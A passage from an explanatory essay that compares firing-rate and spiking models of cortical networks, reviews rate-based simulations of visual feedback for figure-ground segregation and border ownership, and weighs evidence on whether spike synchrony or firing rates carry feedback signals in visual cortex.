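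One test used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple spiking model that adds up its input, leaks some of it, and spikes at a fixed threshold. This was a hard case because the input changed within about 5 milliseconds and the rate swung between 0 and 100 spikes per second. The prediction still had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual rate and a typical error of about 8 spikes per second. Just rescaling the input gave a correlation of 0.78 and an error of about 14 spikes per second. When Ostojic and Brunel varied the background noise, the correlation stayed above 0.9 as long as the noise was stronger than 2 millivolts.

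The method failed when the noise was very weak, around half a millivolt. Spikes then lock on to particular features of the input, and the predictions were hardly better than the rescaled input. The predictions also got worse for inputs strong enough to drive the neuron at hundreds of spikes per second, partly because neurons respond faster when they are already firing fast, while a standard rate unit has a fixed time constant. For a neuron model with a more realistic spike onset, shortening the time constant as the rate rose kept the correlation above 0.95 even for strong inputs.

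A high correlation can still leave a sizeable error, though. In a more detailed model that includes the ion channels behind each spike, this adaptive version reached a correlation of 0.99, but its typical error was 5 spikes per second. Chance variation between trials explained only about 1 spike per second of that error.

None of these neurons sent signals to each other. In a recurrent network, an error in one area's rate becomes an error in the next area's input and eventually returns to the first area, so a model that predicts separate neurons well may not predict feedback well. Schaffer, Ostojic and Abbott (2013), in *A Complex-Valued Firing-Rate Model That Approximates the Dynamics of Spiking Networks*, also tested connected networks. They measured how irregularly the neurons fired with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between spikes divided by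 the average gap. It is 0 for a neuron that fires at perfectly regular intervals and 1 for one that fires completely at random.

A standard rate model with a well-chosen time constant matched the spiking population almost perfectly when the neurons were unconnected and the coefficient was 0.8. The match worsened rapidly as firing became more regular, and at 0.1 the model missed most of the large swings that partial synchrony produced. Schaffer and colleagues fixed this by making the rate a complex number whose real part is the actual firing rate. A complex number can rotate while it shrinks, so its real part can swing up and down as it settles. Their model was quantitatively accurate for coefficients between about 0.1 and 0.7, and above that range it still behaved much like the spiking neurons. They were mainly interested in slower changes and allowed a small shift in time when measuring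 accuracy, so the result is little evidence about exact timing.

They then built randomly connected networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with outside input that would make the neurons fire regularly, 50 times a second, if they were unconnected. Some connection strengths gave steady activity, while others made the neurons synchronise, so that both populations' rates rose and fell together about 50 times a second. A network of standard rate units did not oscillate anywhere in the range they tested. The complex-valued version predicted very accurately where synchrony would begin for one type of spiking neuron, and fairly well for two others. When the network had no inhibition, it predicted steady firing for those two types, but the neurons synchronised.

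Schaffer and colleagues note that noise in the cortex tends to be high, which favours standard rate models, but that it drops considerably when sensory input arrives. A standard rate model of vision may therefore be least reliable just after a stimulus appears. How much this matters for the later feedback depends on how much of the synchrony survives and whether the feedback uses it.

### An exact equation needs a second variable

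For one kind of spiking network, theorists no longer have to approximate. Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, derived rate equations that are exact when the network is infinitely large. Their neurons are quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, which means that the voltage rises faster and faster as it grows, until the neuron spikes and resets. Each neuron is connected to all the others and has its own fixed level of background drive. With time and voltage in rescaled units, the equations are:

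dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r²

Here r is the population's firing rate and v its average voltage. The typical background drive is η̄, Δ measures how much the drive differs between neurons, J is the strength of the recurrent connections, and I(t) is the outside input.

The derivation follows the whole distribution of voltages in the population. Montbrió and colleagues assumed that this distribution keeps a bell-like shape with long tails, called a Lorentzian. Its centre gives the average voltage and its width gives the firing rate, so two numbers describe everything about the population that affects its later activity. By 2015 mathematicians had proved that related systems settle into this shape. They had not proved it for this exact system, but simulations and theoretical arguments strongly suggested that it does too.

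The first equation shows that a population's average voltage affects how its firing rate changes, which a model with rates alone leaves out. Take two populations with Δ = 1 and r = 0.5, one with an average voltage of +0.5 and the other −0.5. The first population's rate is rising at about 0.8 per unit of time, while the second's is falling at about 0.2. If both receive the same input, a standard equation with only a rate variable has to predict the same next step for both.

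Montbrió and colleagues compared their equations with a simulation of 10,000 spiking neurons. When they switched on a steady current, many of the neurons fired together for a while, and the equations reproduced the resulting decaying oscillations. The researchers could also calculate how synchronised the population was from its firing rate r and mean voltage v. Ordinary rate models can't represent synchrony, but some models built from smooth variables can. If the theory required only some degree of synchrony in a population, and not that particular cells spike together, a smooth model could represent that.

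Besides infinite size, exactness requires that every neuron connect to every other, that the differences between neurons stay fixed over time, and that their background drives follow a Lorentzian distribution. The last condition seems to matter least, since simulations with other distributions behaved very similarly. When Montbrió and colleagues replaced the fixed differences with independent noise in each neuron, the equations matched the network only qualitatively. Exact equations also don't guarantee long-range prediction. With one rapidly oscillating input, the activity became chaotic, and the equations and the simulation of 10,000 neurons soon diverged despite starting from the same r and v.

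Later work has extended this approach. *Suppression of synchronous spiking in two interacting populations* (2021) models one excitatory and one inhibitory population with four equations, two for rates and two for voltages, whereas Wilson and Cowan used two in total. In the original model neurons, the voltage goes to infinity at every spike. *Two-phase quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons* (2026) gives an exact description for neurons whose voltages stay finite. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the voltage variable as what makes such models closer to the underlying neurons than the Wilson-Cowan equations are.

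The exact equations also show when the older Wilson-Cowan equations are good enough. Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017), in *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, studied networks of inhibitory neurons, which readily produce gamma rhythms (roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second). A Wilson-Cowan equation for the same population produces no such rhythm unless the modeller adds a time delay. In the spiking network, the rhythm arises because the neurons' voltage dynamics synchronise their spikes. This mechanism weakens when the synapses are slow, and if the outside input is also slow, the exact equations reduce to the Wilson-Cowan equations. Adding a time delay can give the Wilson-Cowan equation a rhythm, but by a different mechanism from the one in the spiking neurons, which matters if the model is supposed to be an emulation.

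### Fluctuations, small populations and learning

The approach of Montbrió and colleagues depends on a particular type of neuron. Nicola and Campbell (2026), in *Approximate Macroscopic Dynamics of Spiking Neural Networks*, developed an approximation for a broader class of simple spiking neurons. Their approximation keeps track of the distribution of the neurons' starting voltages. In a simulation of 100,000 unconnected neurons that all received the same constant input, they made the population's rate follow a square wave, a ramp or a sawtooth by choosing the starting voltages. A model that assumes asynchronous firing would predict a constant rate in each case.

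In networks of 5,000 connected neurons, their equations followed fast fluctuations that the older asynchronous equation missed. But they have different restrictions: outside inputs must change slowly, either the synapses must be slow or the connections weak, and every neuron must receive enough input to keep firing. Even then, the equations became less accurate as the simulation went on, because they cannot predict how the neurons gradually become more or less synchronised. These limitations matter for modelling feedback, which acts some time after the stimulus and may come through strong connections.

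Other corrections restore the fluctuations that averaging removes. Cowan and colleagues describe how Ohira and Cowan (1997) and Buice and Cowan (2007–2009) turned the original theory into a random process, in which activity can vary around its average. Schwalger and Chizhov recommend the refractory density method, which tracks how long ago the neurons in a population last fired. With this information, a model can include synchrony and fix the other shortcomings they find in the usual rate models.

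Increasing the size of a network doesn't always remove fluctuations. In a balanced network, excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, and if each neuron also has relatively few connections, the random arrival of single spikes affects the dynamics even in very large networks. *Low dimensional dynamics of a sparse balanced synaptic network* (2025) treats these arrivals as noise whose intensity depends on the population's firing rate. The complete description is an infinite chain of equations, from which the paper derives models with only a few variables. These models represent how noisy the input is at a given rate, but not when each spike arrives.

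Correlations matter for learning too, and Lamme's argument from plasticity makes this relevant to recurrent processing. Suppose two neurons each fire in 10 per cent of short time windows. If they fire independently, they are active together in 1 per cent of windows. If they always fire in the same windows, they are active together in 10 per cent. A Hebbian rule that multiplies their average rates gives the same result in both cases, though the synapse in the second case has had ten times as many chances to strengthen. *McKean-Vlasov Equations for Large Networks of Neurons with Adaptive Asymmetric Edges* (2026) analyses large networks whose connections change with activity and, under simplifying assumptions, reduces them to equations for averages and covariances, which measure how far quantities vary together. Only experiments can establish whether plasticity in the visual cortex needs a finer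 measure than this, down to the order of individual spikes.

### The same averages from different neurons

Even a perfect match between average rates would not show what produces them. In the two-area example, suppose that a modeller records r₂, cuts the feedback connection, and plays the recording back into the lower area at the same strength. The lower area's rate then follows the same curve as before and settles at 16.7 spikes per second, although the higher area no longer sends it anything. The modeller has to intervene to see the difference. Adding 1 spike per second to the visual input eventually raises r₁ by 1.7 in the intact loop, but only by 1 with the recording, which cannot respond to the change. A model that responds correctly to such interventions has the right feedback between areas, and the equations for r₁ and r₂ can respond correctly without simulating spikes.

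Firing-rate equations can't show which neurons take part. Suppose each area has 1,000 cells, and each cell in the lower area receives feedback from 50 cells in the higher one. In one network, those 50 are cells it helped to activate, so its own signals tend to come back to it. In another, the modeller has shuffled the feedback connections, so a cell's signals mostly come back to its neighbours. If the cells are otherwise alike and each sends and receives the same total amount of feedback, a and b are identical in the two networks. The average rates will also be the same, even when an experimenter changes the input to the whole area. But silencing one cell in the higher area would weaken different lower-area cells in the two networks.

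A population rate model can therefore have the same average feedback dynamics as the cortex without having the same causal structure among neurons. This is also true of the exact equations, which lose no information about individual wiring only because they describe a network in which each neuron receives the same recurrent signal from all the others. The average dynamics may be enough on the algorithmic reading of recurrent processing theory, but they are not enough on the implementational reading if the units in question are single neurons.

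A neuron-level rate model can distinguish the two networks because it keeps the individual connections, but it makes the influence between neurons continuous instead of having it arrive in separate spikes. The usual justification for this change assumed that every neuron has many duplicates, other neurons with almost the same input, whose spikes can be averaged. Real neurons with distinctive connections may not have any. *Emergent Rate-Based Dynamics in Duplicate-Free Populations of Spiking Neurons* (Schmutz, Brea and Gerstner, 2025) shows that duplicates are not necessary. As a spiking network with irregular connections and no duplicates grows, its behaviour can converge to that of a network of rate units. The result depends on concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends slightly on each of many independent random events is rarely far from its expected value.

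So in a large enough network of this kind, a modeller can remove the spikes and keep the average dynamics and the pattern of connections between individual neurons. That makes neuron-level models much stronger candidates for emulation than population models. But the result holds only because the randomness of many separate spikes averages out, and it would not carry over to a cortex whose feedback depends on particular neurons spiking together.

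## Rate-based simulations of feedback in visual cortex

Several research groups have built networks without spikes whose V1 units respond first to the edges of a figure and later to its whole surface, as V1 neurons in monkeys do. Lamme and Roelfsema helped build some of the earliest. Lamme treats the late response to the surface as a sign of recurrent processing. If smooth activity variables are enough to produce this response, then the response itself is no reason to think that the theory requires spikes.

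### Figure and ground in five areas

In *Figure-ground segregation in a recurrent network architecture*, Roelfsema, Lamme and colleagues (2002) addressed a conflict between finding the boundary of a textured figure and grouping the lines inside it. To find the boundary, units that respond to similar lines should inhibit each other, so that changes in texture stand out. To group the lines, the same units should support each other. Their network does both by using separate connections, with inhibition between neighbours within an area and support through feedback from the area above.

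In *Interactions between higher and lower visual areas improve shape selectivity*, Jehee, Roelfsema and colleagues (2007), including Lamme, developed this network further. Their version models V1, V2, V4 and two areas in the temporal lobe, TEO and TE. V1 has one 64-by-64 grid of units for lines tilted left and another for lines tilted right. Each higher area has a quarter as many units as the one below, so TE has two 4-by-4 grids. A unit's activity is a continuous variable that represents the mean activity of a pool of similar neurons, so this is a population rate model.

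Jehee and colleagues first ran the network without feedback, on a square of lines tilted one way against a background of lines tilted the other way. V1 units at the edge of the square responded most, because some of their neighbours lay on the background, where units with the same preference were silent and did not inhibit them. Units inside the square were no more active than units on the background. In monkeys with damage to higher visual areas, V1 neurons also signal the boundary of a figure but not its surface. In the network's higher areas, the edges merged into a single blob. TE units responded differently to a bar and a square, but the same way to a square and a cross with outlines of equal length.

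With feedback switched on, activity from TE went back down the hierarchy, and V1 units inside the figure gradually became more active than those on the background. The feedback multiplies the input that a unit receives from below, so a unit without such input gains nothing. With the published connection strengths, the multiplier rises by 30 per cent, from 2 when the feedback unit is silent to 2.6 when its activity is 0.2. This multiplication helps to explain how a blurred signal from TE can fill in a sharply defined square. Just outside the edge, units that prefer the square's texture have no input to multiply, and units that prefer the background's texture get a smaller boost from the feedback.

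The stronger V1 signal then travelled up again, and TE units began to respond differently to the square and the cross, which differ in area. The peak related to the square's area came 66 milliseconds after the peak related to its outline. Face-selective neurons in monkeys show a similar delay of about 51 milliseconds between signalling that something is a face and signalling whose face it is. The comparison is loose because the monkeys saw faces, while the network received textured shapes.

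The model matches recordings partly because Jehee and colleagues chose connection strengths from a range in which the V1 units behaved like real V1 neurons, and set the length of a time step to fit V1 data. The late change in TE is better evidence because it occurred whenever V1 represented both outlines and surfaces, without separate tuning. The "feedforward" version of the network kept its horizontal connections, which count as recurrent in Lamme's theory, so removing the feedback removed only the recurrent processing that fills in the surface.

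Jehee and colleagues use their network to show that feedback can add spatial detail to the responses of higher areas. This is a claim about how signals change, so building the network does not commit Lamme to thinking that it sees anything. A researcher can accept the claim and still believe that the network lacks something a conscious brain has.

Their second set of simulations shows why it would be hard to infer experience from the signal. In crowding, people cannot identify an object because others are too close to it, although they can still report the group's average features. When Jehee and colleagues put squares and crosses close together, the TE units responded differently to four squares than to a mixture, but swapping a square with a cross did not change their response. V1 still filled in each shape accurately. Lamme could say that people in this situation experience details they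 cannot report, and a workspace theorist would deny it, much as they disagree about the unreported squares in Scholte's experiment. The simulation can explain why people fail to report the details, but it cannot show whether they experience them.

### Spikes without loops

A network can also separate figure from ground without feedback. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (Supèr, Romeo and Keil, 2010) describes a purely feedforward spiking model with three layers that does this through inhibition from the surrounding region. Supèr had earlier worked with Lamme on the recordings that linked late V1 activity to detection. Some rate models with loops also produce figure-ground signals, and they are better candidates than this spiking model because the theory's central distinction is between recurrent and feedforward processing.

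Either mechanism can separate a figure from its background, so timing distinguishes them better than the final result does. *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019) points out that purely feedforward models predict roughly the same delay for every stimulus, whereas recordings show that the signal arrives about 30 milliseconds later when a figure has illusory contours instead of real ones. The effects of damage to higher areas also help distinguish the mechanisms, and the network built by the theory's founders reproduces those effects.

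### Which side an edge belongs to

When a light square lies on a dark background, the edge between them belongs to the square, which neuroscientists call border ownership. Many neurons in V2, the area above V1, signal border ownership by firing faster when the object is on one particular side of the edge, even if the part of the image they respond to directly is the same whichever side the object is on. A short piece of the edge isn't enough to show where the object is, so a neuron that covers only that piece must get the information from elsewhere.

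Jehee, Lamme and Roelfsema (2007), in *Boundary assignment in a recurrent network architecture*, proposed that feedback from higher areas determines which side of a boundary is the figure. In Stringer's (2016) description, circuits in a higher layer collect information about the surrounding boundary and relay it through feedback to an earlier layer. The network includes TEO and TE, and the level at which it groups an object depends on the object's size. Tschechne and Neumann (2014), in *Hierarchical representation of shapes in visual cortex*, gave feedback a similar role in a model with continuous activity variables. In their model, local signals in V2 narrow the possibilities to the two sides of an edge, and feedback from the inferotemporal cortex, the region that includes TE, determines which side is the figure.

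Hu and Niebur (2017) test what feedback contributes in more detail in *A recurrent neural model for proto-object based contour integration and figure-ground segregation*. Their network has three areas, V1, V2 and V4, and each unit represents the mean firing rate of a population. Units in V4 respond to extended contours or to edges arranged roughly in a circle, and send feedback to the V1 and V2 units that helped to activate them. As in the founders' network, the feedback can strengthen a response but not start one. Hu and Niebur note that NMDA receptors could produce this effect in the brain, though their equations include the effect without modeling the receptors.

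Hu and Niebur gave the network patterns of short, randomly oriented bars, some of which included a line of up to seven aligned bars. Monkeys had done a similar task while experimenters recorded from V1 and V4. In both areas, the model's responses to the line grew with its length, as the monkeys' had. The model's responses fell almost to baseline when Hu and Niebur shifted alternate bars slightly out of line. The table gives the signal strength for a seven-bar line as d′, the difference between the average responses to the line and to random bars, relative to how much the responses vary.

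| Condition | d′ in V1 | d′ in V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from V4, with attention to the contour | 6.66 | 11.59 |
| Feedback from V4, no attention | 6.08 | 7.80 |
| No feedback from V4 | 3.77 | 6.38 |

Cutting the feedback reduced the signal by 38 per cent in V1 and by 18 per cent in V4. V1 kept more than half of its signal because horizontal connections still linked units along the line. Hu and Niebur present these results as a prediction, since they knew of no experiment that had removed all feedback from V4 without disturbing other connections.

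The model matches recordings from monkeys broadly, but less well in detail. Hu and Niebur fitted one set of parameters to three sets of recordings, covering contours, border ownership and attention. The model's d′ values are much higher than the monkeys', probably because its units have no noise of their own. Its V4 activity also dips sharply soon after the stimulus, unlike the recorded activity. Border-ownership signals appear almost at once in the model, whereas in monkeys they lag the first response to the edge by about 20 milliseconds. Hu and Niebur attribute this difference to the model's lack of conduction delays, which a modeller could add without adding spikes.

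### Photographs and V2 neurons

Most of these networks received squares, crosses or bars that the modellers had already divided into orientations. In 2019, Hu and colleagues built one that takes photographs as input. It detects edges by brightness and colour, then passes them to pairs of border-ownership units, one for each side of an edge. Grouping units, which respond to edges arranged in a ring, send feedback to these pairs.

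In Hu and colleagues' model, both units in a pair start with the same activity, so the network has no border-ownership signal until feedback arrives. For example, if an edge has a strength of 10, both units stay at 10 without feedback. If feedback favours one side by 1, the model's equation raises that side's unit to 14.6 and lowers its opponent to 5.4. The signal depends entirely on feedback because Hu and colleagues designed the model that way.

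The network has fewer than ten free parameters and needs no training. On a standard set of photographs, it chose the correct side of an edge 71.5 per cent of the time. The best of the trained computer-vision methods in the comparison scored 74.7 per cent, and people scored 83.9 per cent. The network settled after two or three passes up and down. Hu and colleagues assume that each pass takes about 10 milliseconds, which gives a total of 20 to 30 milliseconds, close to the delay in V2. This agreement depends on the assumed duration, and a model that works in whole passes is a poor guide to what happens within a pass.

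Hu and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from 140 neurons, focusing on 13 that preferred the same side of the edge in more than 80 per cent of the scenes tested. On a scale where 1 means identical response patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, the model's average similarity to these neurons was 0.44, and the neurons' average similarity to each other was 0.54. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model is indistinguishable from the 13 neurons, which is generous because their test treated averages that differed by up to 0.25 as equivalent, and the model's similarity was significantly above zero for only 7 of the 13.

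The model explained only between a fifth and a quarter of the explainable variation in the 13 neurons. Across all 140, it explained a smaller share, either 8 or 14 per cent, as the paper gives conflicting figures. Some of the shortfall is expected because many V2 neurons have other functions. But a model that leaves most of the variation unexplained is far from an emulation of V2, even if it identifies figures well. Hu and colleagues also say that their rate-based approach cannot address synchrony between border-ownership neurons that respond to the same object.

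### Tracing a curve with three types of cell

Rate models can include more biology than these examples do. In *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) simulated a task in which a viewer must find which of two blue dots lies on the same curve as a red dot. People take longer when the curve is longer, and in monkeys, enhanced V1 activity spreads gradually along the curve.

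The network has separate units for pyramidal cells, which are excitatory, and for two types of inhibitory cell, called VIP and SOM after molecules they produce. SOM units normally suppress the pyramidal units. The red dot activates one pyramidal unit strongly enough to overcome this suppression. That unit excites nearby VIP units through horizontal and feedback connections. The VIP units inhibit the SOM units there, which frees the next pyramidal unit along the curve from suppression. The process repeats until the enhanced activity reaches the blue dot. Because the VIP units only remove inhibition, the network avoids the runaway activity that can occur when excitatory units excite each other directly.

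The enhanced response spreads at four spatial scales. It spreads quickly where the two curves are far apart, because units with large receptive fields can carry it, and slowly where the curves nearly touch, because only units with small receptive fields can keep them separate. In the simulation, a narrow gap between the curves delayed the enhanced response beyond the gap but not before it, and V1 recordings from monkeys show the same pattern. Four scales also explained human reaction times better than two or three. In a task with filled shapes, the network explained 55 per cent of the variation in reaction times, out of a possible 67 per cent given the noise in the data. With shapes taken from photographs of natural scenes, it explained 15 per cent out of a possible 24.

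Mollard and colleagues' network learned its recurrent connections from reward, starting with curves 3 pixels long and working up to 7. It then traced all fifteen 30-pixel test curves correctly, so it had not merely memorised the training examples. An earlier version, in which excitatory units supported each other directly, did worse on long curves because the enhanced activity faded along the curve.

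The learning rule is relevant to Lamme's argument from plasticity because it lets recurrent activity guide learning in a network that has no spikes and no NMDA receptors. Once the recurrent activity has settled, each connection changes according to the activity on both sides of it, a feedback signal from the chosen response, and the difference between expected and actual reward. Mollard and colleagues consider the rule biologically plausible because each connection uses only information available at that connection, but they took some shortcuts that a brain could not. Units at different positions shared connection strengths, and the separate feedforward part learned through backpropagation, a standard engineering method that sends error signals backwards through a network. In their earlier work, a similar network learned without shared connection strengths but needed about seven times as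 many trials.

### One circuit with and without spikes

These results show that rate models can produce signals like those in the visual cortex. It is easier to judge whether spikes would have changed the outcome when modellers build one version of a circuit with firing rates and another with spiking neurons. Joglekar, Mejias and colleagues (2017) did this for a network of many cortical areas in *Inter-areal balanced amplification enhances signal propagation in a large-scale circuit model*, using measurements of the direction and strength of connections between areas in macaques.

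They asked how a signal can travel through the cortex without dying out or setting off runaway activity. Feedback makes this harder, because excitation returning from higher areas can destabilise the lower ones. Their solution is balanced amplification, in which strong excitation briefly boosts a signal before strong inhibition brings it back down.

In a small example, an excitatory and an inhibitory population each have a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and a brief input raises excitatory activity to 1. If the excitatory population excites itself with a strength of 4 and receives no inhibition, its activity grows without limit. The growth is temporary if the excitatory population also excites the inhibitory population with a strength of 4, and the inhibitory population inhibits both with the same strength. Excitatory activity then rises to about 1.9 after 7.5 milliseconds, because inhibition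 takes time to build up, and falls to 0.14 by 50 milliseconds. Another area could pass on this amplified signal.

Joglekar and colleagues found that balanced amplification let signals travel effectively between areas while keeping activity stable, in both their population rate models and their spiking network. The rate models therefore did not succeed merely because they left out spikes. But the two kinds of model agree about how average activity spreads through the cortex, which is what rate models should capture best. Their agreement is weaker evidence about how particular neurons in V1 and V2 exchange signals.

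## Whether cortical feedback signals are carried by firing rates or spike timing

Joglekar and colleagues' rate and spiking circuits match in average activity, but real neurons might also exchange information through the exact timing of their spikes. Neuroscientists have argued about whether they do since the 1980s, largely over recordings from the visual cortex, and Lamme and Roelfsema ran several of the main experiments. A standard rate model can represent the signals that recurrent processing theory relies on if feedback changes how fast neurons fire, but not if it changes which neurons spike together.

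Lamme and Roelfsema's figure-ground recordings show a clear change in firing rates. When monkeys saw a square of slanted lines, their V1 neurons went through three phases, which *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* places at about 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds. A neuron's firing depended first on the slant of the lines, then on whether the neuron's patch of the image lay on the square's boundary, and finally on whether it lay inside the square. A rate equation can follow changes this slow, but the same spikes could also carry a second signal in their timing.

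### Two ways to mark an object

*Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt in which people briefly saw coloured letters, such as a blue T and a brown R, and sometimes reported a brown T. They had registered the letters and colours but combined them wrongly. Neuroscientists call the task of combining such features correctly the binding problem, and have proposed two main solutions.

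Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that each neuron sends two signals. Its firing rate shows how well the stimulus matches the neuron's preferences, and the timing of its spikes shows which object the feature belongs to. When someone sees a blue T and a brown R, neurons for "T" and "blue" would spike within a few milliseconds of each other, and neurons for "R" and "brown" would spike together at other moments. All four groups could fire 40 times a second, so a standard rate model would have the same four firing rates whether the T was blue or brown.

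Roelfsema defends the other solution, in which the brain raises the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to one object. The neurons for "T" and "blue" might fire 50 times a second while those for "R" and "brown" stay at 40. A rate model can represent this, and the figure-ground networks Roelfsema helped build already do. But the brain can mark only one object at a time this way, whereas synchrony could mark several.

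### The case for synchrony

The first experimental support came from cats. Gray and colleagues (1989) found that V1 neurons synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar than to two shorter bars. The neurons tended to fire in a gamma rhythm. Wolf Singer, a co-author of that study, reviews later findings in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*. When a single long contour moves across the visual field, the neurons that respond to it typically synchronise. When two overlapping contours move in different directions, the neurons split into two groups that synchronise internally but not with each other at the scale of milliseconds, as von der Malsburg's proposal predicts.

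The result most closely connected to consciousness comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception switches between them. Fries and colleagues (1997) recorded from the visual cortex of awake cats with a squint. Neurons that responded to the image the cat currently perceived became more synchronised, and neurons that responded to the suppressed image became less so. Their firing rates did not change correspondingly. Roelfsema co-authored the paper, though he now rejects binding by synchrony.

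Attention studies also link gamma synchrony to behaviour. In *Gamma-band synchronization in visual cortex predicts speed of change detection*, Womelsdorf, Fries and colleagues (2006) trained monkeys to watch for a change in one stimulus while ignoring another. The monkeys reacted fastest when neurons responding to the relevant stimulus showed strong gamma synchrony. But attention also raises firing rates, and Roelfsema notes that gamma activity and firing rates tend to rise together. The increase in gamma could therefore be a by-product of faster firing. Roelfsema can't explain the rivalry experiment this way, because synchrony changed there without a matching change in rate.

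Fries later proposed that synchrony also controls which neurons influence each other, a hypothesis called communication through coherence. If inhibition silences a group of neurons 50 times a second, incoming spikes have the most effect when they arrive during a short window in each 20-millisecond cycle. A higher area would therefore respond mainly to the lower-area neurons whose rhythm was aligned with its own. If feedback works like this, a model that averages over 20 milliseconds would misrepresent both the content of feedback signals and where they have an effect.

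A rate model with a finer time scale might do better, because even a population rate model can include synchrony between groups of neurons. *Cortical Synchrony as a Mechanism of Collinear Facilitation and Suppression* uses Wilson-Cowan oscillators, which are pairs of rate equations for excitatory and inhibitory populations whose activity rises and falls rhythmically. The model uses synchrony between these oscillators to explain why aligned neighbours make a faint line easier or harder to see. Other modellers have used such oscillators to group contours and separate figures from backgrounds.

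### Tests in monkeys that group features

Lamme and Spekreijse (1998), in *Neuronal synchrony does not represent texture segregation*, tested the synchrony hypothesis with the kind of display Lamme had used to study recurrent processing. They showed monkeys textured figures on textured backgrounds and recorded from pairs of sites in V1. If synchrony marks the figure, two sites on the same figure should synchronise more than one on the figure and one on the background. Most often, the two kinds of pair were equally synchronised.

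In *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex*, Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse (2004) used a curve-tracing task in which monkeys mentally followed one curve to a red circle, ignored a second curve, and then looked at the circle. V1 neurons fired more for the curve the monkeys were following, but pairs of neurons were about equally synchronized whether they responded to the same curve or to different ones, with correlation coefficients around 0.01 in both cases. One of the three monkeys showed no synchrony. Roelfsema and colleagues also designed displays in which grouping two contours reduced the synchrony between their neurons.

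Even a correlation of 0.01 can matter when thousands of neurons share it, so the stronger evidence against the synchrony hypothesis is that correlations did not differ between same-curve and different-curve pairs. Spikes also tended to coincide only within roughly 100 milliseconds, which is far too loose for the hypothesis, and gamma synchrony did not appear.

The same experiment did find one kind of correlation that depended on grouping. The firing rates of two V1 neurons rose and fell together across trials, most strongly when the neurons responded to the same object. Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse traced most of this correlation to fluctuations in attention. A modeller can add these fluctuations to a rate model by varying an attention signal from trial to trial.

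Both experiments were in V1, so grouping could still have affected synchrony elsewhere. Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?*, recorded from MT, an area that responds to motion, in monkeys viewing partly hidden objects. Synchrony between spikes depended little on whether features belonged together. Gamma synchrony in local field potentials, the summed electrical signals of many nearby cells, was sometimes significantly stronger for grouped features. But this difference was small compared with the variation between recording sites. It also shrank when the experimenters removed image differences near the recorded neurons' receptive fields, the parts of the visual field to which those neurons respond.

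That last result suggests a way to reconcile the cat and monkey experiments. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure*, which defends a role for synchrony, describes V1 synchrony as depending on whether a stimulus is continuous and whether its parts have similar orientations. One long bar is more continuous than two short ones. Synchrony in V1 could reflect these local properties of the image without marking which parts the brain has assigned to the same object.

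Distance is another problem for the synchrony hypothesis, because gamma synchrony in V1 disappears over a few millimetres, whereas the head and legs of an animal in a picture can activate human V1 neurons that are centimetres apart. Gabriel, Al-Shaikhli, Saam and colleagues at the University of Marburg, who are sympathetic to the hypothesis, found the same limit. They report that local gamma synchrony in monkeys follows figure-ground organisation, but accept that its short range challenges the hypothesis for larger objects.

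Some recordings support figure-ground synchrony, which conflicts with Lamme and Spekreijse's result. Most of the direct tests still count against synchrony as a general code for grouping. They are weaker evidence on whether timing affects how feedback works, because recordings from a few pairs of sites could miss coordination at the synapses where feedback arrives.

### Synchrony and detection

*Synchrony dynamics in monkey V1 predict success in visual detection* (van der Togt, Supèr and colleagues, 2006), which Lamme also co-authored, gives synchrony a larger role. It compared trials on which monkeys detected a textured figure with trials on which they missed it. Before the stimulus appeared, V1 neurons tended to spike together within a broad time window. Afterwards, the synchrony weakened and the window narrowed. The change was larger when the monkeys detected the figure.

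Detection went with a greater loss of synchrony, so this isn't evidence that synchronised spikes bind the figure together. But Van der Togt and colleagues suggest that the change reflects a shift from loose, widespread interactions to interactions on a finer scale of space and time, and that figure-ground discrimination requires this shift. If they are right, a rate model that leaves out the finer timing could miss part of the process.

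Their data also fit a simpler explanation. The reduction came from slow components of the shared activity, and slow shared fluctuations can make it harder to read a stimulus from a population of neurons. *Sensory coding accuracy and perceptual performance are improved* reports a similar benefit in monkeys, which judged differences in orientation correctly on about 73 per cent of trials when the cortex was desynchronised and about 71 per cent when it was synchronised. The effect was about the same whether or not the recorded neurons were sensitive to the difference, which suggests a change in the general state of the cortex. A rate model with a shared noise term could represent such a change. The narrower synchrony that remained after the stimulus is harder to represent, but Van der Togt and colleagues' correlations do not show that it helped the monkeys see the figure.

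### Whether the cortex can use synchrony

Synchrony between neurons can carry information only if other neurons respond to it. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, argued that cortical neurons could not easily distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones. They first considered a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. After any one input spike, three more arrive within 5 milliseconds about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the neuron fires only when four spikes arrive within that window, it produces about one accidental spike per second, which is rare enough for a real signal to stand out.

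Shadlen and Movshon estimate that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it fires. At 300 input spikes for each output spike, a neuron firing 20 times a second would receive 6,000 spikes a second, or 30 in every 5 milliseconds, so almost every input spike would coincide with others by chance. A narrower window would make chance coincidences rarer, but Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons can respond selectively to such precise timing.

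If higher areas work out which features belong together, feedback would have to impose the right timing on the right V1 neurons without affecting their neighbours, and Shadlen and Movshon considered the known feedback connections much too coarse for this. They add that synchrony would at most signal the result of grouping and would not explain how the brain works out the groups. Raising firing rates doesn't explain that by itself either, though in the figure-ground networks the connections that spread the higher rates also do the grouping.

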